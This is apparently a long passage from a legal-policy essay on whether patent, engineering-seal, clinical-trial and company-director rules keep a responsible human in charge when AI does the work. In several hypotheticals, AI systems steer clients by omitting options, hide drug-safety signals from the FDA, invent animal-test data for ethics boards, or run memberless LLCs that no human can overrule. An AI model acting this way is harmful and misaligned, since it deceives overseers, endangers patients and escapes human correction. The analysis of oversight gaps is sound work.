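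Digger could demand documents from Fortress through discovery because the two were in a lawsuit. Discovery could also uncover AI prompts and outputs. Novak Druce Carroll advises companies to keep these, along with dated drawings and a note of which person conceived each feature. Such records protect an engineer who did the work, but if the AI supplied the solution, they give a challenger evidence. A company in that second position therefore has a reason to keep poor records, though it would then struggle to prove that a human had the idea. Discovery would happen only if the patent were valuable enough for someone to fight over.

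Disputes over who is entitled to a patent are less useful against falsely naming a human inventor when a machine devised the invention, because there may be no other human with a claim to it. A dispute would arise only if two people both claimed to be the inventor, such as the employee who wrote the prompt and the one who spotted the answer.

The American oath also requires the named person to swear that they believe they are an inventor. Thaler refused to name himself in the United States because he thought it would be a materially false statement to the government. But the law on AI-generated ideas is unsettled enough that many people could honestly take the oath. Thaler was in an unusually weak position to do so because he had stated in writing for years that he was not the inventor.

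### Whether recognising the answer counts as inventing

Calling the named person a proxy assumes that the machine did the substantive work. One reply is that whoever poses a problem and recognises the answer is a real inventor. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht reports that most of the legal scholars it consulted would give the title to the person who sees the output and recognises it as a patentable invention. On this view, patent law is concerned with the result, not how it was reached, which is why people can patent things they discover by accident. American law offers some support for this, since the USPTO notes in its notice that Samuel Morse remained the inventor of his telegraph even though he had sought information from the best experts he could find.

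The antibiotic halicin fits the reply well. In 2020 researchers at MIT used a neural network to screen more than 100 million compounds, and it identified a molecule that had begun as a possible diabetes drug. R&D World reports that the resulting patents and applications name human scientists. The researchers had decided to look for antibiotics and directed the search, so it would be odd to call them proxies.

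Mondaq's *When AI Generates The Idea* describes a harder case. A battery engineer asks an AI system how to speed up charging without producing more heat. The system reads thousands of patents and papers, finds an overlooked relationship, proposes a new design and predicts its performance. The engineer sees the design's value and tells the team to build it. According to the article, the engineer may still be the inventor under current law. But the engineer started with only a goal, which does not count as conception, and the system supplied both the solution and the reasons for thinking it was good.

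People can also contribute a great deal to a project without contributing its central idea. In an experiment by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 designed and ran more than 36,000 protein-synthesis experiments in a robotic laboratory and cut costs by 40% against the previous benchmark. According to R&D World, staff improved the quality of the reagents and decided when to show the model an important preprint. But GPT-5 had proposed the key change of reagent before it saw the preprint. Nobody filed a patent, but if somebody had, the staff could have listed plenty of work and it would still be unclear whether any of them had conceived the key change.

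The reply is convincing when recognising the answer takes skill, such as when a chemist tests dozens of candidates or sees a use that the system missed. It gets weaker as the system does more of the ranking and explaining, until the human is only agreeing with it. By Thaler's own account, this was the case with DABUS.

Even when the named human really is the inventor, the declaration they sign covers only who devised the invention. In the battery example, the AI system also drafts the patent claims and recommends further filings to protect similar designs, which could determine what competitors are allowed to build. The engineer could truthfully sign the declaration without having thought about those filings.

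## The licensed engineer's seal

An engineer who seals a drawing promises more than a named inventor does, because the seal implies that the engineer had responsible charge of the work behind the drawing.

Under the Wisconsin Administrative Code, the licence holder who prepared engineering plans, specifications or reports, or directed their preparation, must sign, seal and date each sheet, although a bound volume may need this only once. In California, section 6732 of the Business and Professions Code makes it illegal for anyone without a licence to use an engineer's seal. Many candidates never get a licence. In Florida, 962 of the 2,105 people who took the professional examination in the year to June 2025 failed it, according to Raybon (2025) in *From the Executive Director*, the state licensing board's newsletter.

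States define responsible charge in different ways. The shortest definition, from NCEES, is "direct control and personal supervision". Section 6703 of California's code defines it as "the independent control and direction, by the use of initiative, skill, and independent judgment" of engineering design or investigation, and specifies that the phrase does not refer to financial liability. The Alabama Administrative Code includes legal responsibility for the work in its definition. Oregon's rule, *Responsible Charge*, lists acts that count as evidence of it, such as choosing the method, communicating with clients and correcting errors.

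### Plan stamping

Plan stamping means sealing work that one neither prepared nor supervised. It is an offence even if the drawings are sound. A city reviewer sees only the finished sheets, which do not show what the designer forgot to consider or why somebody rejected a safer layout. The reviewer has to trust that a competent person controlled the design decisions.

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American professional body, takes a strict view of control. Under the definition in its *Responsible Charge*, the engineer must be active "from conception to completion", and reviewing drawings afterwards is not enough.

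Courts have sometimes accepted less involvement from the engineer who seals the plans. Robert Kany, a Florida engineer, sealed plans for two houses that an unlicensed draftsman had drawn. Kany had reviewed the plans, corrected them and checked them against the building code. Florida's board revoked his licence, arguing that an engineer in responsible charge must initiate the concepts and weigh the alternatives. In *Kany v. Florida Engineers Management Corp* (2007), a Florida appeal court reversed the revocation because the state's rule allowed an engineer either to make the engineering decisions or to review and approve other people's proposals before anyone carried them out. The judges cared most about the final plan, because builders would work from it. They left Kany with a reprimand for negligence over one of the houses, and added that an engineer who takes a fee to seal plans without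 verifying them still breaks the law.

A Missouri engineer, Bruce Bird, took over a warehouse project after its architect demanded another $17,000 and refused to seal the plans until he got it. Bird modified and sealed the plans, and the state board suspended him for three years because he had not supervised the architect. In *Bruce F. Bird, P.E. v. Missouri Board of Architects, Professional Engineers* (2008), the Missouri Supreme Court reversed that decision. It reasoned that the duty to supervise applies to unlicensed staff such as draftsmen, and that Bird did not have to supervise another licensed professional. An AI system has no licence, so Bird's case would not help an engineer who sealed its work unsupervised, though Kany's case might.

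Penalties for plan stamping vary widely. PDH-Pro's *A Tough Lesson*, an article from a training company, describes a Kentucky engineer who sealed a technician's plan and had not heard of the project until someone asked him to sign. He received a $5,000 fine and a 60-hour ethics course. A record from the Wisconsin Department of Regulation and Licensing shows that Arizona's board suspended a man for 36 months in 1986 for sealing other people's plans, among other offences. FBPE's *John P. Stoppi, PE* (2018), a notice from the Florida board, reports that an engineer received a reprimand, a $1,000 fine and an ethics course for a related offence, certifying inspections that never took place.

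Florida also publishes yearly totals. In the year to June 2025, according to Raybon's newsletter, the board received 192 complaints about engineering practice, issued 17 final orders, suspended two licences and revoked none. It renewed 41,603 licences that year, or about 2,400 for every final order, and the orders cover every kind of offence. Nearly all of Florida's engineers may supervise their work properly, but because the board relies on complaints, it would report much the same figures if many did not, as long as their buildings did not fail.

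Some people use an engineer's seal without the engineer's involvement. The Maryland State Board for Professional Engineers' *Illegal Use of Seals and Registration Numbers* describes a significant increase in misused seals, including on work that customers bought through the freelance platforms Fiverr and Upwork. The board traced one offender, who had used three engineers' seals, to Bangladesh. Property owners and inspectors often discover these frauds when they try to contact the engineer named on the drawing. The Florida Board of Professional Engineers' *Carlos Sotelo* (2022) records a $5,000 fine for a man who filed plans with the City of Miami under a dead engineer's seal. The Maryland board advises using digital signatures, which verify who signed. That advice is more important when software that can draw a bridge can also copy an image of a seal.

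### The Hyatt Regency walkways

A genuine seal can also fail as a safeguard. On 17 July 1981, two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. The Missouri Court of Appeals described how this happened in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988).

The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one. In the original design, six long steel rods ran down from the atrium roof through both walkways. Each walkway was connected to the rods separately, so the fourth-floor connections supported only the fourth-floor walkway. The steel fabricator, Havens Steel, had trouble with this arrangement and proposed two sets of shorter rods, one to hang the fourth-floor walkway from the roof and the other to hang the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor one.

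The change left the total weight on the roof the same, but the fourth-floor connections now had to hold up two walkways instead of one. It was as if two people were hanging from a rope and the lower one let go of it and grabbed the upper one's legs, so that the upper one's hands had to hold both. Together the walkways weighed 142,000 pounds. If the six fourth-floor connections shared the load equally, the load on each rose from about 11,800 pounds to about 23,700, not counting the people on the walkways. Federal investigators found that the connection had 60% of the capacity required by the city's building code as first designed, and 31% as built.

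Jack Gillum, the president of the structural engineering firm, had sealed the structural drawings. Daniel Duncan, the firm's project engineer, was in direct charge of the work. Duncan's drawing of the connections omitted load information and looked like a finished design, although he later testified that he had expected Havens to design the connections. Gillum sealed the drawing without reviewing it or making sure that anyone else had.

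Several people then came close to finding the fault. A technician at the firm asked Duncan about the strength of the rods and the change from one rod to two, and Duncan told him it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". The architect asked too, and Duncan, who had not done the necessary calculations, assured him that the new arrangement was sound. Duncan and Gillum approved Havens's detailed drawings without checking the connection. Later, part of the atrium roof collapsed during construction because of poor workmanship, and the owner paid the firm to check the whole atrium. Gillum promised to look at every connection in the hotel himself. The firm reported that the walkways were satisfactory, but it had checked only the steel in the roof.

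The seal failed as a check, because the engineer with the seal had not looked and the right question came from a technician without one. But it did determine who was responsible. Under Missouri's statute, an engineer who sealed any plan was responsible for the whole engineering project unless he expressly disclaimed other documents, which Gillum had not done. He argued that he could not answer for drawings that Havens's staff made later, because he had no authority over them. Both engineers also said that engineers customarily left such connections to the fabricator, but the court held that no custom could override the statute.

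In January 1986 the board voted unanimously to revoke both men's licences and the firm's certificate to practise, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Engineers in Skywalk Collapse Appeal for Return of Licenses*. The Court of Appeals upheld the revocations in 1988. It found that the engineers had shown "conscious indifference to a professional duty" and could have been disciplined even if the walkways had never fallen. But the board filed its complaint more than two and a half years after the collapse.

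### The NSPE opinion on AI

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review considered AI in Case 24-2, published as *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. An environmental engineer had to write a report on a contaminant and to design changes to a site's groundwater infrastructure. The mentor who used to review the engineer's work had retired, so the engineer had AI software draft the report and a different AI tool produce the plans. The engineer checked the report's key facts against journal articles but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client then found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

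The ethics board did not object to the use of AI in itself. It considered that the engineer had kept the report under their direction and control by reviewing it thoroughly, but had wrongly uploaded the client's confidential information to an open tool and left out technical citations. It found that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge of the plans. The board concluded that the engineer had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it. That conclusion is somewhat at odds with the board's own discussion, which said that the AI's contribution warranted disclosure.

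The board's reasoning about supervision is also hard to reconcile with NSPE's definition, which it quoted. If reviewing documents after somebody has prepared them is not enough, even a perfect review of the AI-generated plans would have failed. Yet the board accepted the report largely because the engineer had reviewed it afterwards. The board may have treated the two differently because a report mostly describes things, whereas plans contain engineering decisions. The board also compared AI to an intern, saying that the engineer should set guidelines and constraints in advance and then challenge the intern's recommendations. That would give the engineer some control from the start, but it does not settle how much of the design the intern may decide.

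The board's older opinions on software do not settle the question either. In Case 90-6, it allowed engineers to seal documents made with computer-aided drafting and design tools, whether they used the tools themselves or directed other engineers who did. In Case 98-3, it found it unethical for an engineer to use a CD-ROM to offer design services in a field where he had no experience. The CD-ROM's advertising had told engineers that they could design a highway without ever having designed one. An engineer who could design a footbridge unaided but has an AI system do all of it is competent, unlike the CD-ROM user, but may make fewer of the decisions than someone drawing on a computer.

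### What regulators expect

Regulators agree that the engineer remains fully responsible when AI does some of the work, but they differ on what the engineer must do before sealing the work. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI like any other software. Under the opinion, engineers should review AI output for completeness and accuracy and should not use AI to work outside their competence. The board saw no need for a new rule.

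The North Carolina licensing board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) are stricter. Engineers must oversee all input data and be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. They should also keep records that demonstrate their responsible charge. Reproducing the output has a clear enough meaning for a beam calculation, which the engineer can repeat by hand or with conventional software. But suppose an AI system compares thousands of layouts for the footbridge and recommends one. An engineer could reproduce the calculations and confirm that this bridge would stand without learning that the system recommended it because the city's reviewer tends to approve that type.

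In 2025, NCEES adopted a position statement calling for independent checks of AI output and clear documentation of methods, data and assumptions, and urging state boards to write their own guidelines or rules. The Idaho Board of Licensure of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) circulated the statement to Idaho's engineers but noted that it was not part of the state's law or rules.

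In Canada, PEGNL, the regulator for Newfoundland and Labrador, issued a more detailed *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* in May 2026. Engineers must tell clients when AI materially influences a design, and must record which version of the tool they used and how they validated its output. An engineer facing discipline cannot use the software as a defence. The guideline also says that conventional engineering software needs care because its developers built in engineering assumptions that the user has to understand. With most tools based on large language models, the user cannot inspect the internal logic, and PEGNL accepts that full verification may be impractical. It expects more human review to compensate, including independent verification by "traditional methods or professional judgment". Because of the "or", an engineer could claim to have used professional judgment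 after simply reading the drawings.

Raybon, the Florida board's executive director, asks whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" what an algorithm produced. She says Florida law still requires a licensed engineer in responsible charge, and she thinks the technology is moving faster than the regulation.

### Supervising software that produces the whole design

Boards wrote their definitions of responsible charge for projects on which people worked for weeks or months, so a supervisor could check the work and change it along the way. If an AI system delivers a complete design in 22 minutes, as Wilke's agents did with the shelf bracket, the engineer has little to supervise between writing the instructions and receiving the drawings.

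As one remedy, the engineer could have the system stop after proposing a span, after choosing a material and before producing the drawings, and could ask for alternatives each time. This comes closest to the involvement "from conception to completion" that NSPE requires, but the engineer gives up some of the speed that made the system attractive.

The other approach is to rely on a thorough review at the end, as Kany did. Florida's rule required engineers to have personal knowledge of the abilities of the technical staff doing the work, and Kany's case was stronger because he had known Thomas for seven or eight years and thought him a "darn good" draftsman. An engineer could get similar knowledge of an AI system by testing it on problems with known answers, which PEGNL requires as part of verifying a tool. But the engineer would have to test the system again whenever its developer updated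 it.

Florida's rule, as the court quoted it in Kany's case, also made the engineer responsible for selecting which alternatives to investigate. If engineers did this, it would be much harder for an AI system to steer a client towards a particular bridge by leaving out better options. The rule's test was whether the engineer could answer questions about the decisions in enough detail to show that they had made them. An engineer who had chosen nothing could prepare for those questions by reading the AI system's explanation of its choices, and might give convincing answers.

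The engineer must also be able to refuse. Florida's penalty rule, *Disciplinary Guidelines; Range of Penalties; Aggravating and Mitigating Circumstances* (2025), includes an offence abbreviated as "Professional judgment overruled by unqualified person". The normal penalty for a first offence starts at a one-year suspension, compared with a reprimand, a $1,000 fine and a year's probation for improper delegation. An engineer whose client presses them to accept an AI system's design therefore has a strong reason to resist if they have noticed something wrong with it.

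### Work that needs no seal

Much engineering in the United States needs no seal. The Missouri statute in the Hyatt case exempted a manufacturer's full-time employees when their engineering related to making, selling or installing the manufacturer's products. Other states have versions of this rule, known as the industrial exemption. Wilke's shelf bracket could fall under Missouri's version if a bracket manufacturer's own staff designed it, with or without AI.

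In the Hyatt case, the Court of Appeals thought the exemption appeared to cover employees of a steel fabricator such as Havens, whether or not they were engineers. The judges took this as a further reason to hold Gillum and Duncan responsible for the connections, since the board could not discipline the fabricator's staff. A factory product may have no engineer of record to hold responsible, so an AI system could design products for a manufacturer without any engineer's seal.

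The people who build AI design tools do not necessarily need an engineering licence either. In a position statement, NSPE (2023) argued that those who design, develop or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers.

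## The sponsor and investigator of a clinical trial

A company can sign for a drug trial as its "sponsor", although only a human can seal a drawing or count as an inventor. *Investigational New Drug Application*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), defines the term to cover any individual, company, university or government agency that "takes responsibility for and initiates a clinical investigation". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014) also makes the sponsor responsible for managing the trial and setting up its financing.

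Both sets of rules require named humans below the company. The most important is the investigator, usually a doctor, who conducts the trial at a particular hospital or clinic. An investigator must be an individual, and a large trial has many.

### What AI did for rentosertib

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Average survival after diagnosis is three to four years, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a page from PUMCH, the Beijing hospital whose doctors led the drug's trial. Insilico Medicine, which developed the drug, used one AI program, PandaOmics, to find a protein to target and another, Chemistry42, to generate molecules that block it.

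Insilico sponsored the trial, and *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren et al., 2025) reports the results. It was a phase 2a trial, an early test of whether a drug is safe and seems to work in patients. According to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, 71 patients took part, and adverse events were about as common on placebo as on the drug. MedPath's *AI-Discovered Drug Rentosertib Shows Promising Phase IIa Results for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that over 12 weeks, the amount of air patients could force out after a deep breath rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in those taking 60 milligrams of the drug a day and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in those taking a placebo.

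That is encouraging, but the trial split its 71 patients among several doses and a placebo, so each group was small. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that patients live with for years. In 2024 Insilico was already planning a potentially pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a drug, according to GEN's *Insilico Plans Pivotal Trial for AI-Based IPF Candidate*.

AI chose the target for the drug and designed the molecule, but people treated the patients. *Preliminary Phase 2a readout for a novel drug* quotes one of the investigators, the lung specialist Toby Maher, who mentions a second phase 2a trial then recruiting in the United States.

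### From molecule to first dose

An AI system can design a molecule like rentosertib, and a laboratory can test it on animals, without anyone signing as sponsor. Someone must sign before the drug is given to a person. In the United States, the sponsor must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The application includes the animal results, the manufacturing method and the trial's protocol, which sets out who will receive which dose and what the researchers will measure.

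An authorised representative of the sponsor signs the application's cover sheet, Form FDA 1571. This commits the sponsor not to begin the trial until the application takes effect, and to have an ethics committee review the trial. The form also names who will monitor the trial and who will evaluate safety information. The application must also identify the people who concluded from the animal studies that the trial was reasonably safe to begin, and give their qualifications. An AI system could write the whole summary of the animal studies, but a human would still have to adopt its conclusion and could refuse to.

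The FDA then has 30 days to object by ordering a clinical hold. If it does nothing, the trial may begin, whereas a builder in Los Angeles has to wait for the permit. For a first trial in humans, which generally involves 20 to 80 people, the grounds for a hold include an unreasonable risk of harm, unqualified investigators, and missing or misleading information. In later phases, the FDA can also stop a trial whose design is clearly too poor to meet its objectives. In Europe, the sponsor needs authorisation before the trial can begin. When a trial covers several countries, assessors with no financial interest in it have up to 45 days to review the scientific part of the application, or longer if they ask the sponsor for more information.

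An ethics committee, which Americans call an institutional review board, must also approve the trial. Kutz (2009) told Congress in *Human Subjects Research* that an American board needs at least five members, including a scientist and a non-scientist. It must find that the plan minimises the risks to participants and that those risks are reasonable given the expected benefits. Participants can also refuse, because the investigator needs each one's informed consent.

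Before taking part in a trial, each investigator must sign Form FDA 1572. The investigator promises to "personally conduct or supervise" the trial, follow the protocol and report harm to the sponsor. The investigator also confirms having read and understood a brochure on the drug's risks. This resembles an engineer's responsible charge, but it covers the treatment of patients rather than the design of the product. An investigator could keep all of these promises without knowing how an AI system arrived at the molecule.

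Some investigators break the promise to supervise. Kutz described a 47-year-old man who died in 2002 during a trial of an antipsychotic drug at a Texas research centre, after 22 days of fever, a rapid heartbeat and other symptoms. The lead researcher had repeatedly handed control of the trial to a man not licensed to practise medicine in the United States. The FDA also found that the ethics board had not supervised the trial adequately.

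The FDA can bar investigators from all research that supports applications for products it regulates. It must first find that they "repeatedly or deliberately" broke the rules or submitted false information, so a single careless signature would probably not be enough.

### Who decides that the drug caused harm

Once patients start taking the drug, the investigator must immediately tell the sponsor about any serious adverse event, even one that seems unrelated to the drug. The investigator also gives an opinion on whether the drug might have caused the event, and the sponsor then makes its own assessment. If the event is serious and unexpected, and evidence suggests the drug caused it, the sponsor must notify the FDA and all the investigators within 15 days of deciding that it qualifies. For an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction, the sponsor must notify the FDA within seven days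 of first receiving the information. If the sponsor concludes that its drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk, it must end the affected trials within five working days.

An AI system that did the sponsor's safety work would have a good deal of influence over what the FDA learns and when. Suppose a drug slightly raises the risk of chest infections, which are common in people with damaged lungs. Each of ten hospitals sees one more infection than usual, and no investigator is concerned. Only the sponsor receives all ten reports. If the system classed every infection as unrelated to the drug and the employee responsible for safety agreed, the FDA would get no urgent report. The sponsor's annual report must summarise the most frequent and most serious adverse events, so the FDA might notice the pattern there, but by then many more patients could have taken the drug.

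### What the sponsor can delegate

Sponsors often hire a contract research organisation, a company that runs trials for others. Under the American rules in the eCFR, the sponsor may transfer any or all of its obligations to such a company in writing. The FDA can then take the same action against the contractor as against a sponsor. Any obligation not transferred in writing stays with the sponsor.

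European sponsors can also delegate all their tasks, but they remain responsible, particularly for participants' safety and the reliability of the data. Under ICH E6(R3), the 2025 revision of the international guideline on good clinical practice, the sponsor may similarly pass activities to service providers but keeps ultimate responsibility for them. It must also oversee work that those providers subcontract.

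These rules do not allow a sponsor to transfer its obligations to software. The American rules define a contract research organisation as a "person", and the European regulation allows delegation to an individual, a company, an institution or an organisation. If a contractor uses an AI system to review safety reports, the contractor or the sponsor is responsible for the result. Regulators will therefore always have a person or organisation to hold responsible, although the responsible party may not have understood the system's reasoning.

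The law also creates some demand for local proxies. A sponsor based outside the European Union normally needs a legal representative there, either a person or an organization, who is responsible for ensuring that the sponsor meets its obligations. Member states can waive this requirement and accept a contact person, who only receives communications. In the United States, if the person signing the application has no address in the country, an attorney, agent or other official who has one must countersign. These proxies act openly and lawfully, and a contact person may know very little about the drug.

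### Whether an AI system could do all the sponsor's work

Assuming the company has human directors, an AI system could do nearly all of the sponsor's work under the company's name. It could write the protocol, pick the hospitals, draft the brochure and assess the safety reports. Employees would sign as the authorised representative, the monitor and the safety reviewer. The monitor must be qualified by training and experience, but the American rules do not specify how much of the monitoring this person must do without software. They also do not require a different person for each role. One doctor can be both sponsor and investigator, so the smallest lawful trial needs only one human signatory, besides the people at the FDA and on the ethics board who review it.

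The investigator's work is harder to delegate to an AI system. The system might choose suitable patients and recommend doses, but the investigator may give the drug only to patients under their own supervision or that of a named colleague who is responsible to them. If the investigator simply followed the system's recommendations, their signature on Form 1572 could still be genuine, because signing it does not commit them to making each decision unaided.

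European lawmakers expect AI to do more of this work. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would amend the clinical trials regulation. Science|Business' *First part of the long-awaited Biotech Act* reports that the Commission hopes to cut costs by as much as 80–90% through AI-enabled trials. Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2025) notes that the proposal anticipates guidance from the European Medicines Agency on using AI to design, conduct and analyse trials. Jones Day's *The Proposed European Biotech Act 100 Days On* (2026) reports that the amendments would apply to trials of all medicines, including conventional chemical drugs. Alston & Bird reports that the EU's data protection authorities broadly supported the plan in March 2026 but asked for clarification in several areas.

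The proposal would not change who signs. The Council of the European Union's *Consolidated version of proposed amendments to the Biotech Act* (2026) adds a definition of "AI system" to the trials regulation and leaves the definitions of sponsor and investigator unchanged. If savings as large as the Commission hopes for came mostly from employing fewer people, the remaining signatories would have to answer for much more work that no colleague had read.

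### The undercover test of ethics boards

Kutz worked for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. Between January 2008 and March 2009, his team tested how carefully ethics boards review trials. They invented a medical device company whose only premises were a mailbox, a researcher with a forged CV and medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. They then sent three real boards a plan for testing the device on people, choosing boards that required little initial paperwork.

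One board unanimously approved the plan after asking for simpler language in the consent form. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identifies the board as Coast IRB, a Colorado company. The other two boards asked such detailed questions that the team gave up, and a member of one later called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

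None of the three boards questioned the forged CV or licence, just as some patent offices accept an inventor's name without checking it. But two of them read the plan and resisted it because they thought it was dangerous. Even with a false researcher whom everybody accepted, GAO's team still needed a plan that could pass review.

Three boards are too few to show how often boards fail, especially since the team chose undemanding ones. The test is also weaker evidence about drug trials than about device trials. Coast believed the team's false claim that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale, and concluded that no further risk assessment was necessary. A company with a new drug could not begin a trial with only an ethics board's approval, because the FDA would also have to receive the application.

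The team also set up a fake ethics board. It advertised "Fast Approval!", and a real company asked it to approve another clinic for a trial involving invasive surgery. The Department of Health and Human Services registered the board and accepted it as the reviewer for the fake device company. Three employees at the department handled about 600 such registrations and applications a month, and officials told GAO that they did not check whether the information was true.

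Since July 2009, every board that reviews trials of FDA-regulated products has had to register with the department. This requirement would not have stopped GAO's team, which had already registered its fake board. Coast closed later in 2009. GAO's later report, *Institutional Review Boards*, charts the mergers of independent boards that formed a company called Advarra. Mergers make it harder for sponsors to shop around for a lenient board because there are fewer to choose from, but a weakness at a big board can affect many more trials.

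GAO's team did everything online or by fax, and it failed with the two stricter boards because it lacked the expertise to answer their questions. An AI system could use the same channels, and a capable one might answer the questions well. One board asked for the results of animal tests that the plan mentioned. The system could invent those results too, and the board couldn't repeat the tests because it would have no laboratory.

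An inspector who visited would soon notice that the clinic was only a mailbox, but inspections have been rare. In 2007 the health department's inspector general estimated that the FDA had inspected about 1% of trial sites between 2000 and 2005, and people still usually cite that figure. Kutz put the number of trial locations in the United States at more than 350,000. At a site that no inspector visits, the investigator may be the only person independent of the sponsor who knows whether the patients and their results are real.

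## Company directors, nominees and companies run by software

A company can sponsor a drug trial, hold a bank account and sign the contract to build a footbridge. An AI system that acted through a company could therefore satisfy several signatory requirements, although it would still need an engineer to seal the footbridge drawings. How much human control remains depends on which people the law requires a company to have and what it expects of them.

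### Who has to run a company

Section 155 of the UK Companies Act 2006 requires every company to have at least one director who is a natural person, though the others may be companies. Section 141(b) of the General Corporation Law of Delaware, where many large American businesses are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person. An AI system cannot be a director in either place, because it is neither a natural nor a legal person.

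The rules are looser for the American limited liability company, or LLC. Its owners, called members, govern it through a private contract called an operating agreement. They can run the company themselves or appoint managers, and both members and managers may be other companies. In effect, this flexibility lets "a contract" act as a legal entity, as Bayern (2021) puts it.

The public record of an LLC might not name any human who controls it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) notes that many states do not require an LLC to disclose its owners. Wyoming, for example, requires only the company's name and the details of a registered agent, who receives legal papers for the company.

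### Directors who rely on others

Courts have held that directors cannot leave everything to somebody else. Without that rule, requiring human directors would achieve little. The cases, however, were about human subordinates and advisers.

Barings Bank collapsed in February 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, lost £827 million. He ran both the trading and the office that recorded the trades, so he could hide his losses. In *Re Barings plc (No 5)* (1999), the English High Court disqualified three former Barings directors. It held that directors may delegate work and trust their subordinates to a reasonable extent, but they must keep supervising and know enough about the business to do so.

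In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), the Federal Court of Australia considered directors of the Centro property group who had approved accounts with serious errors, including about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt listed as long-term. Management had prepared the figures and the auditors, PwC, had missed the mistake. The court held that this did not excuse the directors, who had to read and understand the accounts themselves and compare them with what they knew about the company's debts.

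Suppose the company that wants the footbridge uses an AI system to compare contractors' bids. On the reasoning in *Barings*, its directors may do this if they understand construction contracts well enough to notice a bad recommendation and have some source of information besides the system. A system that chose the contractor and then wrote the progress reports would be in much the same position as Leeson. *Healey* requires directors to read more closely, but it concerned annual accounts, which directors must approve by law, and it does not oblige them to read every contract.

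Neither judgment requires directors to come up with decisions themselves. A board that studied each of the system's recommendations and then accepted all of them could comply with both.

Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or from another carefully selected "person" whom they reasonably believe to be an expert. Software is not a person, so a director who relied on it directly might not be covered. An employee could solve this problem by presenting the system's report as their own.

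A nominee director is registered as a director but acts on another's instructions. In Britain, nominees have the same duties as other directors, including the duty to exercise independent judgment. Section 173 of the Companies Act makes an exception to that duty when directors act in a way the company's constitution authorises. A founder might therefore try writing into the constitution that directors should follow a particular AI system. Such a clause would probably not excuse them from the separate duty of reasonable care, so a director who carried out an obviously ruinous recommendation could still be liable.

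### Why shadow-director rules may miss an AI system

A person can run a British company without being on the register as a director. British law treats someone as a shadow director if the company's directors are accustomed to following their directions or instructions. Shadow directors can owe duties to the company, and courts can disqualify them. In *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverell* (2001), the Court of Appeal held that advice can count as an instruction and that the directors need not be subservient.

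A person whose recommendations the footbridge company's board always followed could easily meet this test, unless the advice was purely professional. An AI system that made the same recommendations could not, because it is not a person. A court could look for someone behind the system and might find an operator who had told the system which contractor to favour. But if the operator had asked only for good value and the system had chosen the contractor, the operator would have given the board no instruction about whom to hire.

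The registered directors would remain liable even if the court found no shadow director. This gives an AI system's owner a reason to appoint directors who have little to lose.

### A company with no members

A company run by software might not need even a nominee. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American LLC statutes allow a company with no members at all. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, gives four steps:

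1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever a particular piece of software determines.
3. The founder transfers the software's hardware, and any intellectual property in it, to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves the LLC, which then has no members.

The company can still own property, make contracts and go to court. The operating agreement gives legal effect to the software's decisions, and nobody inside the company has the power to overrule them. The software can be simple, like the cloud computing broker Bayern gives as an example. If someone sued the company, it would lose by default without a lawyer, but the founder could put one on retainer before leaving. The state could still regulate the company or try to have it dissolved.

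Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, disputes the fourth step. According to Bayern, Scherer thinks courts would not let an LLC continue once its only member had left. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", so a company without members would no longer be an LLC. Scherer also thinks courts would reject the result as absurd and contrary to the legislature's intent.

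Bayern replies that the New York definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same statute describes cases in which an LLC survives without members. Virginia allows an LLC to start without members and sets no default deadline for finding any. The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model for state legislatures, dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members, but Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change. Even after dissolution, the company continues to exist while somebody winds up its affairs, which can take years.

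Bayern has the stronger argument about wording, but legislators allowed memberless LLCs mainly so that lawyers could set up "shelf" companies before finding owners for them. He concedes that a shelf company differs from one that software runs indefinitely. A judge who disliked the idea could hold that the statute lets a company go without members only temporarily.

He doubts that a judge would get the chance before the company had done a good deal of business. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the LLC. It is unclear what legal wrong they have suffered, or what the court should do with the house, since the seller has already been paid and has no obvious claim to get it back.

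No court appears to have ruled on a zero-member company run by software. *In the Company of Robots* (Bayern, 2021) argues that the arrangement works under existing law, but this is Bayern's own reading of the statutes. Someone may have already tried it without facing a challenge, because operating agreements are private and an outsider would first have to discover the arrangement.

### Members who cannot interfere

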